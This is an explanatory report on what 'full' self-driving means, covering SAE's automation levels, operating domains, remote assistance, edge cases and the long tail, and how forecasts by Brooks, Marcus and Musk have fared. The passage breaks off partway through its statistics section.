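# Edge cases and the meaning of full self-driving

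## How driving is divided between the car and the person

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do the driving, instead of a person, for some or all of a trip. Companies now carry paying passengers in cars with an empty driver's seat, but only in places and conditions they have chosen, and these cars cannot drive everywhere a person can. Such a car may or may not count as fully self-driving, depending on whether "fully" refers to how much of the driving it does or how many of the world's roads it can drive on.

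Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the standard in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition jointly with ISO, the international standards body. SAE took most of its levels of automation from a German scheme that had no category for a car able to drive everywhere. It added one, Level 5, and named it "full driving automation". A newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, keeps Levels 0 to 5 but gives them longer labels that no longer include the word "full". Level 5 is now "automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive".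 SAE warns that the new labels are not the definitions.

### The driving task and the fallback

In the 2021 edition, SAE starts from the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. The task has six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings, which means noticing and recognising objects and events and getting ready to respond; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres such as lane changes; and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. Choosing the destination, route and departure time falls outside the task, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving.

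A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job. Ordinary cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything on the road.

The driver is whoever has to watch the road and respond to events. A car may steer itself and keep its distance for an hour while the person behind the wheel remains the driver, because the system cannot recognise some events. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee behind the standard, gave Brooke and Visnic (2021) the example of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. She said its user is driving and must be ready to take over with or without notice, for instance if another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead.

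SAE treats the fallback as a separate job. The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. A person can respond by taking over and driving on or by stopping the car. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is on) responds by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop on the hard shoulder or, if nothing better is possible, in the lane.

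A system that can drive may still be unable to perform the fallback. Wendling gave the example of a system that can pull over by itself when there is a shoulder, but not when it fails on a bridge without one. Such a system still needs a person ready to take over, and SAE classes it with systems that always hand over to a person.

### The operating domain

A system's operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain") is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include the type of road, mapped area, speed, weather, daylight and state of the lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, by day, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a feature that works only in slow motorway traffic, in fair weather, on roads with good markings and no construction.

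The limits of a domain are somewhat flexible. If a feature needs visible lane lines and they have worn away for a short stretch, SAE allows it to continue for a while by other means, such as using a digital map or following the car ahead. The fallback begins only if the lines stay missing. A company can also set limits for non-technical reasons. It may keep its cars out of a district because it expects little revenue there or does not want the risk.

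SAE International says that a level means little without its domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on enclosed tracks away from other traffic, qualify as Level 4. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is harder to build, despite its lower number.

### The six levels

| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who does the fallback | Operating domain |
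|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | The person, with help on steering or speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The person, with help on steering and speed | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The automated driving system | The person, after an alert or an obvious fault | Limited |
| 4 | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | Limited |
| 5 | The automated driving system | The automated driving system | Unlimited |

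The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person supervises, and SAE International (2021) states the duty in its chart for the general public: "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety". At Level 3 the person may look away from the road but has to stay "receptive". SAE compares this to noticing a ringing telephone, which doesn't require listening for it. At Level 4 anyone in the car is a passenger, including someone asleep in the driver's seat.

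The levels describe features, although people often speak of "a Level 4 car". One car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is the level of the feature in use. The exception is a vehicle that only an automated driving system can normally drive, where the level describes both the feature and the vehicle.

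The manufacturer decides a feature's level, according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE states that no complete set of tests could establish the level from the outside. A prototype intended as Level 4 is therefore Level 4 even while a test driver sits in it, ready to take the wheel. The design also determines the person's role, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for the fallback.

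A level therefore does not measure how well a feature drives, and two Level 4 systems might crash at very different rates. SAE does not rank the levels by merit and rejects fractions such as 2.5, and Wendling was just as firm that there is no "Level 2-Plus". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes the level and the domain together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. That seems the right way to read them, though J3016 provides no way to check whether the developer has kept the promise. Wendling expected liability and rival companies to expose false claims, but this is a prediction about incentives and not part of the standard.

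A manufacturer cannot call a feature Level 4 if the design relies, even occasionally, on a person to perform the fallback, because that feature is Level 3 by definition.

### What separates Level 4 from Level 5

At Levels 4 and 5, the system does all the driving and all of the fallback, and nobody needs to supervise. The levels differ only in their operating domain. A Level 4 feature works within a limited domain, while a Level 5 feature can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions in which "a typically skilled human driver" could reasonably drive an ordinary car. Its makers may not design it with restrictions on weather, time of day or location within that region.

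Level 5 does not require a car to drive everywhere at all times. SAE names a white-out snowstorm, a flooded road and glare ice as conditions in which a Level 5 car may be unable to drive, as they would also stop a person. The car then performs the fallback, for instance by pulling over, and waits for conditions to improve. SAE also concedes that its wording, taken literally, "might otherwise be impossible to achieve", and it makes an exception for limits unrelated to the car's ability. For example, a car that can manage every road in the United States but may not legally cross into Canada can still be Level 5.

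A Level 4 car and a Level 5 car might both stop at the same flood. If a typically skilled driver could reasonably get through, the Level 5 car should be able to as well, but the Level 4 car might still stop. SAE offers no measure of "typically skilled" or "reasonably", and people who drive through heavy snow every winter may expect more of a driver than people who have never seen any.

SAE says it is incorrect to call a low-speed Level 4 service in a city centre "fully automated", even though its cars have no driver. Its reason is that only a Level 5 car could take a non-driver everywhere that a driver can go. Others use "full" and "autonomous" differently, and SAE avoids "autonomous" and "self-driving" because it considers them too vague.

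### Help from a distance

A car with no driver on board may still rely on people elsewhere. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) reports agreement among researchers and practitioners that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a driver in the car can manage. A remote human can help with the rest in two ways, and which one is used affects the car's level of automation.

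In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and clears the car to proceed. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The car needs no automation for this, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the simple case of an operator at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals.

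Wendling told Brooke and Visnic how the same event could put a car at Level 3 or Level 4. A double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car, and the only way past is across a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If someone in the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car is Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the car carries them out, that is remote assistance and the car is Level 4.

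The standard is a little looser than her example. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks itself at the roadside. A remote driver then drives it back to its yard. The vehicle still counts as Level 4, presumably because it had reached safety before anyone took over.

### Edge cases and the long tail

Situations that call for this kind of help are often edge cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of the field, defines an edge case as "a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention" if the car is to deal with it safely. The survey also reports a distinction between edge cases and "corner cases", in which ordinary conditions combine in an unusual way, such as high speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend. Other writers distinguish the two differently, and many don't distinguish them at all. In this report,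 "edge case" covers both and means a situation that the system was not adequately prepared for, usually because it is rare or combines ordinary things in an unusual way.

A situation that is rare for one driver can be common across a fleet. The literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cites a definition of a rare situation as one that the designers did not write down but that a full fleet would meet often enough to cause trouble. An event that one motorist sees once in thirty years would occur nearly every day in a fleet of ten thousand cars that each drove as much. The long tail is the very large number of such situations, which are individually rare but common when taken together.

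Whether a situation is an edge case also depends on the system. A horse on the road may be an edge case for one company's cars but routine for another's. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) defines corner cases by comparing each new situation with the data used in training. Once developers add similar data to the training set, the situation no longer counts as a corner case.

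Edge cases can arise inside the operating domain, on roads and in weather that the makers approved. These are harder to handle than conditions outside the domain. If the makers have ruled out snow, for example, snowfall is a known limit and the car should have a planned response to it.

### One construction zone at four levels

Suppose a car has four features, one at each level from 2 to 5, and the road and weather suit them all. (The Level 5 feature is imaginary.) Overnight, a crew closed the car's lane and set out cones that lead traffic across the centre line. Nobody announced the work, and the car's map shows an ordinary road.

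With the Level 2 feature on, the person is still the driver, even if the car weaves through the cones by itself. The system might follow the old lane markings straight towards the cones without warning and still be working as designed. The driver must see the closure in time and steer or brake, and the feature must yield immediately when they do.

At Level 3 the person may be reading. The system has to detect the closure and work out whether it can continue. If it can't, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, slowing down if necessary, while the person puts the book away and takes the wheel. The person can then drive through the cones without stopping. Wendling said that handing over in an emergency makes no sense, so if the cones appear suddenly, the car must first avoid them itself. If the person doesn't respond, the car may be able to stop in its lane as a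 last resort.

SAE International works through the Level 4 case in the standard. The car signals to a remote assistant that it cannot get past the roadwork, the assistant sends it a new path, and the car follows that path and finishes the trip. If no usable path exists, the car has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A passenger in a car with a steering wheel may choose to drive on from there, but safety must not depend on it. The feature is still Level 4 even if the passenger arrives late or not at all.

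A typically skilled driver would follow the cones across the centre line, so a Level 5 car must be able to do so too. SAE's scheme allows a remote assistant at this level too. If the crew has shut the whole road, the car may turn round and find another route, as a person would. If it gets stuck at cones that any driver could have passed, it has failed to do what it was designed to do, but SAE would not automatically reclassify it as Level 4 for failing on one road.

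## What "full" autonomy could mean

SAE used the word "full" for Level 5 in its 2021 edition and has since dropped it from the labels, but others still use it in their own ways. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, calls its Level 4 cars "fully autonomous". Tesla sells a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Most uses of "full" autonomy rest on one of four tests. Under the role test, a car is fully autonomous if no human drives it inside its operating domain. Under the reach test, it has to be able to drive wherever a person could. Under the independence test, it has to drive without help from people outside the car. Under the use test, it has to complete the trips that people need. People who apply different tests can therefore agree on the facts about a car and still disagree about whether it is fully autonomous.

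### The words SAE avoids

SAE International rejects the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving" in favour of "automation", which it takes from the dictionary as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. SAE found people using "self-driving" for a car with no driver present, for a car whose occupants are not doing the driving, and for a car in which a system does any part of the driving, even if that system is only adaptive cruise control.

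Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have long used "autonomous" for systems that can make decisions independently and have the authority to do so. Other people later broadened the word until it meant little more than "automated", and SAE objects that this broader sense obscures whether a car depends on anyone else. If a system relies on outside parties for important functions, such as gathering data, SAE would call it "cooperative" rather than autonomous. SAE also objects that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced car obeys its user's commands.

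Waymo also stopped using "self-driving". Its *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (2021) criticizes some carmakers for applying the term to driver assistance, and says the false impression could lead someone to take their hands off the wheel. SAE has much the same concern about the word. But Waymo replaced it with "fully autonomous", and SAE objects to using either of those words for a Level 4 car.

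The ambiguity of "full" comes partly from SAE's own scheme. SAE treats the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role as separate, but for simplicity it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Up to Level 4, a higher number means that the system takes over more of the person's job. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the conditions. "Full" could sensibly mean either that the system does the whole job or that it can do so in all conditions.

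### Role: nobody drives inside the domain

The best argument for Waymo's role test concerns the passenger. Someone with no driving duties can be asleep, drunk, blind or not in the car at all. Marc Ashton, who runs the Foundation for Blind Children, says in Waymo's post that his clients can now travel as independently as sighted people. Tom Egan of the Foundation for Senior Living adds that lane-departure warnings may make older drivers safer but do nothing for those who can no longer drive. Even an excellent supervised system has the same limit, because it still needs someone who can drive.

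John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, thought in 2018 that the limits on where self-driving cars can go were permanent. CarsGuide's *True autonomous cars will never work, says boss of Waymo* quotes him as saying, "Autonomy always will have some constraints." Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018) reports that he did not expect the technology to work in all weather. He told CNN Business (2018) that Level 5 was "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and not even necessary, because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. That trip is a poor example because no road crosses the jungle between Panama and Colombia, so a human can't drive it either, and SAE requires a Level 5 car to cover only its own region of the world. His point about weather is better, since people do drive in snow.

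Waymo still talks this way. When The Michigan Engineer asked Dmitri Dolgov, one of the company's leaders, about achieving Level 4, he began his answer with "Full autonomy".

The obvious objection to the role test is that airport people movers, the driverless shuttles between terminals, easily pass it. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* uses the example of a monorail, which is fully autonomous, but nobody would be impressed if General Motors claimed success with one.

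Waymo's defenders can reply that a claim about role should always come with its domain. "Drives itself between two terminals on a fenced track" and "drives itself on the streets of Phoenix, among cyclists and delivery vans" are both claims of a complete role, and the second is clearly harder to achieve. This reply seems right, but it means that the difficulty is clear only from the description of the domain. A customer can learn almost nothing about where the car can go from "fully autonomous" alone.

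A company can also make it look as if the car has taken over the driver's role. Krafcik, by then no longer at Waymo, said of Tesla's planned taxi service in Austin, Texas, that "There are many ways to fake a robotaxi service", as Electrek reported in 2025. (A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers under an automated driving system.) Tesla opened the service with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* by Rodney Brooks (2026), a roboticist who has scored his own forecasts about self-driving cars every year since 2018. An empty driver's seat is weak evidence of autonomy if someone in the next seat or at a remote desk is ready to take control. A fair test of the role has to cover everyone who supervises the car or can steer or stop it in real time.

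### Reach: the car goes wherever a person could

Level 5 is the most careful version of the reach test. SAE's reason for it is that only such a car could give a non-driver all the mobility a driver has, which is a good answer to Waymo's argument about blind passengers. A blind person who can cross Phoenix alone but can't visit a cousin in the mountains in January still has less mobility than a sighted neighbour with a car. Ordinary usage also favours this test, at least for cars that people own. A taxi company can choose which streets it serves, but a buyer who hears "full" will assume that the car covers the places they drive to now.

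Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has for years made promises about where Teslas will be able to drive themselves, though he often words them in terms of what the person in the car will have to do. In 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year that were reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Brooks quotes a journalist, Victor Luckerson, who took this to mean Level 5. But it could also describe Level 4, because nobody has to pay attention in a Level 4 car while it is operating within the conditions it was designed for.

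Musk's favourite test is whether a person can fall asleep in a Tesla and wake up at the destination. *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, traces that promise back to 2014. In early 2025 Musk said that owners might have the feature in many American cities by the end of that year. In April 2026 he moved the date to the fourth quarter at the earliest, and conceded that the older computer in roughly four million Teslas cannot run it. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October the target was the second quarter of 2027, and only for owners who add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which software confines to a mapped area.

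Six weeks later Musk was "99% confident" that driverless Teslas would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) adds that Musk grew cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The October plan describes a Level 4 service in selected zones, while the December prediction goes beyond even Level 5, which requires a car to work across only one region of the world.

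One objection to the reach test is that human drivers have limits too. Many people with a full licence won't drive in snow, after dark or in central Naples, and nobody calls them partial drivers. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made a similar point in a comment on Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*: "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them."

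SAE answers this by using a typically skilled driver as its benchmark, not the most cautious one. Human reluctance also differs in kind from a Level 4 car's limits. A driver who hates snow and gets caught in it will usually drive home slowly, whereas a Level 4 car at the edge of its domain performs the fallback and waits. Human reluctance also varies, so on a snowy night some taxi drivers stay in and others go out. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so weather that stops one is likely to stop them all.

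A more practical weakness of the reach test is that nobody can show that a car has passed it. Avery Ash, of the transport-data company INRIX, told Scientific American that no test of whether a car outperforms humans could cover every scenario. A car with an excellent record might still be dangerous in rain at night. A Level 5 claim covers many roads and conditions in which nobody has tried the car, so a company can easily promise that reach even though it is hard to check.

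### Independence: no outside human help

Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doesn't consider Waymo's cars autonomous, even in the areas where they operate. "It is not autonomous driving," he says in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). He calls the driving highly automated, with a lot of human work behind the scenes, since remote staff can step in when a car has a problem.

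SAE's remark about "cooperative" systems supports Brooks on the word "autonomous". It doesn't support the idea that a car with remote help falls short of Level 4, or even Level 5, because SAE allows remote assistance at both. Brooks overlooks this when he writes that a service whose cars call on remote humans only looks like Level 4 and is "somewhat less than that in reality". The standard includes worked examples of a Level 4 car getting this kind of help. Brooks may still be right that the public expected something else.

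The independence test is easier to defend on practical grounds than as a definition. A car that needs people can get stuck when those people are busy or out of reach. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. By the company's account they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Two years earlier Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, had described in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* how ten driverless cars stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. In both episodes many cars needed people at once, so the average rate of requests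 would have been a poor guide to staffing needs.

Cost matters too, because taking the driver out of a taxi was supposed to save the driver's wages. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, counts three groups of people who keep Waymo's cars going. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff send the cars instructions, and gig workers use an app called Honk to take jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

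Human drivers also depend on other people. Police officers wave them through red lights, road crews guide them round holes, and tow trucks collect them when they break down. SAE treats some of this help as part of ordinary driving. It does not count an officer who tells traffic over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign as a remote driver, nor a motorist who flashes headlamps to invite someone to overtake. Brooks contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots made by his company, Robust AI, which have no remote operators. He adds that anyone on the warehouse floor can take hold of one and redirect it.

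A defender of the test can distinguish a remote assistant's help from that of police and road crews. They give information or orders to everyone on the road, and each driver works out what to do, while a remote assistant supplies a judgement that the car could not make. This difference is real, but it makes independence a matter of degree. It would be more useful to know how often a car needs somebody else's judgement, and what it does if nobody answers, than whether it ever needs help.

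### Use: the car completes the trips people need

In *Steps to autonomous cars*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that people should ask where autonomy will arrive, not when. Some places are easier to drive in than others, so a car might be Level 4 in one neighbourhood, Level 3 in the next and Level 2 in a third, and pass through all of them on one journey. Evans says companies will deploy such cars wherever they are already useful, rather than wait for one that can drive anywhere from Kathmandu to South Boston.

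Evans's examples are meant to show how awkwardly the SAE levels fit some vehicles. Motorways account for 80 to 90 per cent of a long-haul truck's mileage, so a system that drives only there is useful, even if a person takes over at each end like a pilot bringing a ship into harbour. He also imagines a town that reserves its centre for autonomous vehicles during the day. A taxi that never leaves the centre could look like a golf cart and still handle every trip asked of it. SAE would class this taxi as Level 4, because its domain is limited to the town centre. Evans wonders whether it is Level 5, mistakenly claiming that SAE doesn't say whether a car must cover every use of any car or only every use of that one. Another of his examples is a rubbish truck that follows its crew down the street by itself but needs a driver to return to the depot. He asks whether that is full autonomy or advanced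 cruise control, and whether the distinction matters.

Whether a car needs supervision matters to the person in the seat. A supervised car can complete every trip its owner needs with the owner driving the whole way, so completing those trips is not enough to make a car fully autonomous. Evans recognizes this problem and writes that some questions have a yes or no answer, such as whether you can read instead of watching the road or go to sleep in the back.

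A second difficulty is that covering nearly all of someone's trips may not be enough. If a service covers 95 per cent of their trips and they make three a day, it will fail to take them where they need to go about once a week. A person with a car in the garage will hardly notice, but someone who sold their car, or who never could drive, has to find another way each time.

Evans proposes answering the yes-or-no question separately for each journey. You would enter your route into the map and learn whether today is a "Level 5 day". You might learn that you can sleep all the way, or that the car will drive for the next hour and give you five minutes' notice before you take over. This is a sensible way to offer a limited car to the public, but the assessment made at the start has to hold until the end of the trip, and road conditions may change along the way, for example if a crew puts out cones.

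### Why a narrower domain does not remove surprises

A company can declare almost any difficulty outside its car's operating domain. If this always worked, every Level 4 car would be complete by definition, because anything it couldn't handle would lie outside the conditions it was built for.

Restricting a car to a defined domain doesn't always exclude edge cases. Designers write a domain as a list of conditions that they can foresee and that the car or its operator can check, such as road type and weather. An edge case is often something that nobody thought of, so the designers can't list it. Once they can name a case in order to exclude it, they can also start preparing for it.

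Even a situation that everyone can name may be hard to exclude from the domain. Suppose a company writes "no unannounced roadworks" into the domain, and one of its cars turns into a street that was clear yesterday and meets a row of cones. The car has now left its domain, but it can act on that only if it recognises the cones as roadworks, which was already much of the difficulty. Otherwise it drives on. SAE says that companies design Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits while they run, so every such exclusion adds something else for the car to detect. In SAE's example of unannounced roadworks, the construction lies within the domain.

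Brooks met a case like this near his home in Cambridgeport, a neighbourhood of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He meant to turn right at the end of his block but found the street closed, with a small orange "No Entry" sign about a foot off the ground. His only strictly legal option was to stop, but to get out he had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. No plausible list of road types, speeds and weather conditions would have excluded that trip.

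A second episode, in November 2025, involved an actual driverless car. A delivery truck was stopped outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street while its driver unloaded a pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed away, and it tried twice more before turning round. He infers that a remote human had told it where to go. The street was inside Waymo's service area, and as far as he could tell, the car had not detected the man with the pallet.

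Cutting a domain back reduces how many surprises a car meets and how fast it is going when it meets them. Waymo stopped its driverless motorway trips nationwide in November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco and California's regulator barred them from the state's motorways. This prevents Waymo's cars from repeating the mistake at motorway speed, but they still drive on city streets, where road crews also close lanes. The people mover avoids nearly all surprises because barriers keep everyone else off its track, which a written description of the track could not do.

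Templeton disagreed with Brooks about how much any of this matters. He argued that developers record each oddity their cars meet and run a thousand variations of it in simulation. A car that still gets stuck can call a control centre, and companies can keep empty cars off roads that are often blocked. Brooks replied that in his neighbourhood nobody can avoid such roads. Templeton expected surprises to become rarer and perhaps level off, but never claimed they would run out. He thought the only question was when they would be rare enough to deploy the cars. That is a better question than whether a car is complete within its domain, and answering it takes data on how often surprises happen and how serious the consequences are.

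### Five vehicles and four tests

The table shows how five vehicles do on the tests. The last is an imaginary vehicle that can drive anywhere a person can but needs remote assistance once in 10,000 miles.

| Vehicle | Role | Reach | Independence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport people mover | Passes | Fails | Passes in normal running, because barriers keep surprises out | Passes for trips between terminals |
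| Waymo robotaxi | Passes | Fails | Fails: remote staff advise it | Passes for most trips inside its service area |
| Supervised Tesla | Fails: the person is the driver | Fails: it needs a driver everywhere | Fails: it relies on the driver throughout | Completes trips, but only for someone who can drive |
| Level 3 traffic-jam feature | Passes in the jam, until it hands over | Fails | Fails: a person does the fallback | Fails: a person drives to and from the jam |
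| Imagined car | Passes | Passes | Fails once in 10,000 miles | Passes |

Adding up the passes would be a mistake because it would rank the people mover equal to a car that can drive anywhere. The supervised Tesla does badly even though it may steer for an entire trip on many kinds of roads.

For the imagined car, the independence test looks too strict. CNN Business described 25,000 miles as more than the average person drives in two years, so one request in 10,000 miles comes to about one a year. Most human drivers probably need a stranger's help about that often. SAE would class the car as Level 5 if the remote human only gives advice. But at the same rate, a company whose fleet drives a million miles a day would get a hundred requests for help daily, and many more on the day of a power cut.

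### Who was right about self-driving cars

Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' site Stack Overflow, and John Carmack, a programmer known for the video game *Doom*, have a $10,000 bet that depends on one of these definitions. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. Once the passenger picks a destination, the trip must require no human attention or interaction.

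If the bet had been about role, Carmack would have won already, because people can hail a car with no driver in Phoenix and Los Angeles, two of the bet's ten cities. But the bet specifies Level 5, so those cars don't count. A car that works only in big cities has a limited domain, however many cities it covers. Brooks wrote that no company claimed to have reached Level 5 as of January 2026. The bet has just over three years left. If Musk's latest promise came true, Carmack would win two years before the deadline.

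The terms are still ambiguous. Atwood specifies "all conditions", while SAE requires only those in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A heavy snowfall that stops everyone might or might not count as an emergency. Atwood also doesn't say whose attention the trip must not require. Carmack would win with the imagined car in the table if only the passenger's attention counts, but he could lose over a single call to a remote assistant if anyone's does.

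Whether Brooks's forecasts were right depends on the test. He argued in 2017 that edge cases would keep Level 4 and Level 5 cars, especially empty ones, off the streets for a very long time, and that cars might need to be as intelligent as humans to handle them all. He was mainly criticizing executives who promised driverless cars by 2020, and he was right about them. He has kept a list of twenty forecasts like theirs. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

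In January 2018 he also made dated forecasts of his own, including that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, before 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early, but he didn't count it, because there were humans in the loop. So far, then, his forecast has proved wrong on the role test but not on the independence test.

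Brooks defends the stricter reading by saying that in 2018 everyone understood self-driving cars to be cars that needed no further human control. His reply to a comment on his own essay weakens this defense. When a reader suggested that Uber could have remote drivers take over stuck cars, Brooks guessed that this would be "part of the solution" and doubted only that it would be widely available by 2020.

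His forecast that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred biggest American cities before 2028 holds up under either definition. In the summer of 2026 he relaxed the terms to allow remote operators and declared himself right ahead of time. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. He still ruled out Tesla because, he said, its taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. That may already have been out of date. In July Tesla had announced more than 380,000 miles without supervision (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), and in August the Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

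Marcus's criticism makes two claims, which have fared differently. He wrote in August 2023, a week after California's regulators had let Waymo and another company, Cruise, run their services across San Francisco at all hours. His first claim, which he had been making since 2016, was that machine learning works when the world resembles its training data, and that the world will never stop producing things that don't. A person who has seldom seen a parade can still work out that it's best to stop and wait. One driverless car had just got stuck in wet concrete. Three years and many millions of miles later, this claim still looks right. Waymo's cars drove into motorway construction zones in the spring of 2026, and did it again in the autumn after the company had made corrections. Waymo's own head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*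 (2026) that safe deployment on a large scale takes more than better AI.

Marcus also claimed that expanding before anyone had solved edge cases was "insane". Cruise's experience supported him within months. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and General Motors, its owner, suspended the service and later closed it. Waymo also expanded, and it now gives more than half a million rides a week even though edge cases remain unsolved. It relies on a limited domain, a fallback and people on call, an approach that Marcus's argument barely allowed for.

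Marcus has also changed his test for a self-driving car. In 2023 he wrote that no truly self-driving cars existed, because every supposedly self-driving car had a safety driver or a remote human who could help. In his *Review of past predictions*, he later forecast that "truly driverless cars" would continue to operate in a modest number of cities, mainly in good weather. That fairly described Waymo in 2025, when it served five American cities, none with much snow. But he now assumed that such cars existed, and he defined them as cars in which no human has to attend to traffic, which is Waymo's test.

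## Why rare situations add up: the statistics of the long tail

Nobody needs to plan for one particular event that happens once in 100 million miles, because no driver covers that distance in a lifetime. But if there are 100,000 kinds of event, each equally rare, a car will encounter one every 1,000 miles on average, which is about a month of driving for an ordinary American motorist.

There can be this many kinds of situation because each is a combination of features. Ten features of a street scene with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car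 should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined.

### If every kind is equally rare

Suppose each of the 100,000 kinds of rare situation occurs at random, once in 100 million miles on average. The chance that a fleet has not met a particular kind after n miles is about e^(−n/100,000,000), where e is roughly 2.718.

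| Miles driven | Unusual encounters | Kinds still unseen | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 90% | 1,100 miles |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 37% | 2,700 miles |
| 1 billion | 1 million | About 5 of the 100,000 | 22 million miles |

After 10 million miles, the fleet has met about 9,500 different kinds of unusual situation, but nine out of ten of its next unusual encounters will still be of a new kind. Somewhere between 100 million and a billion miles, new kinds almost stop appearing. This is the hopeful case, because a company that can afford to keep driving will eventually have seen nearly everything. It assumes that the number of kinds is finite and that none is much rarer than the others.

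### If some kinds are far rarer than others

Real frequencies are surely unequal, since roadworks are commoner than loose horses and loose horses are commoner than aircraft landing on a motorway. Imagine ranking every kind from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that the frequency of the kind at rank k falls as k to the power −a. With a = 2, the tenth kind on the list is 100 times rarer than the first. With a = 1.25 it is only about 18 times rarer, so kinds far down the list make up more of the total. Statisticians call such a tail heavy, and the closer a is to 1, the heavier it is. (At 1 or below, the frequencies on an endless list would not add up to a finite total.)

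After n unusual encounters, a fleet has probably met most kinds that make up more than about one encounter in n and missed most of the rarer ones. The frequency drops to one in n at a rank of roughly n to the power 1/a, so the number of kinds seen grows at that rate. Adding up the frequencies of all kinds past that rank gives the share of encounters that are still new, which falls roughly as n to the power −(a−1)/a.

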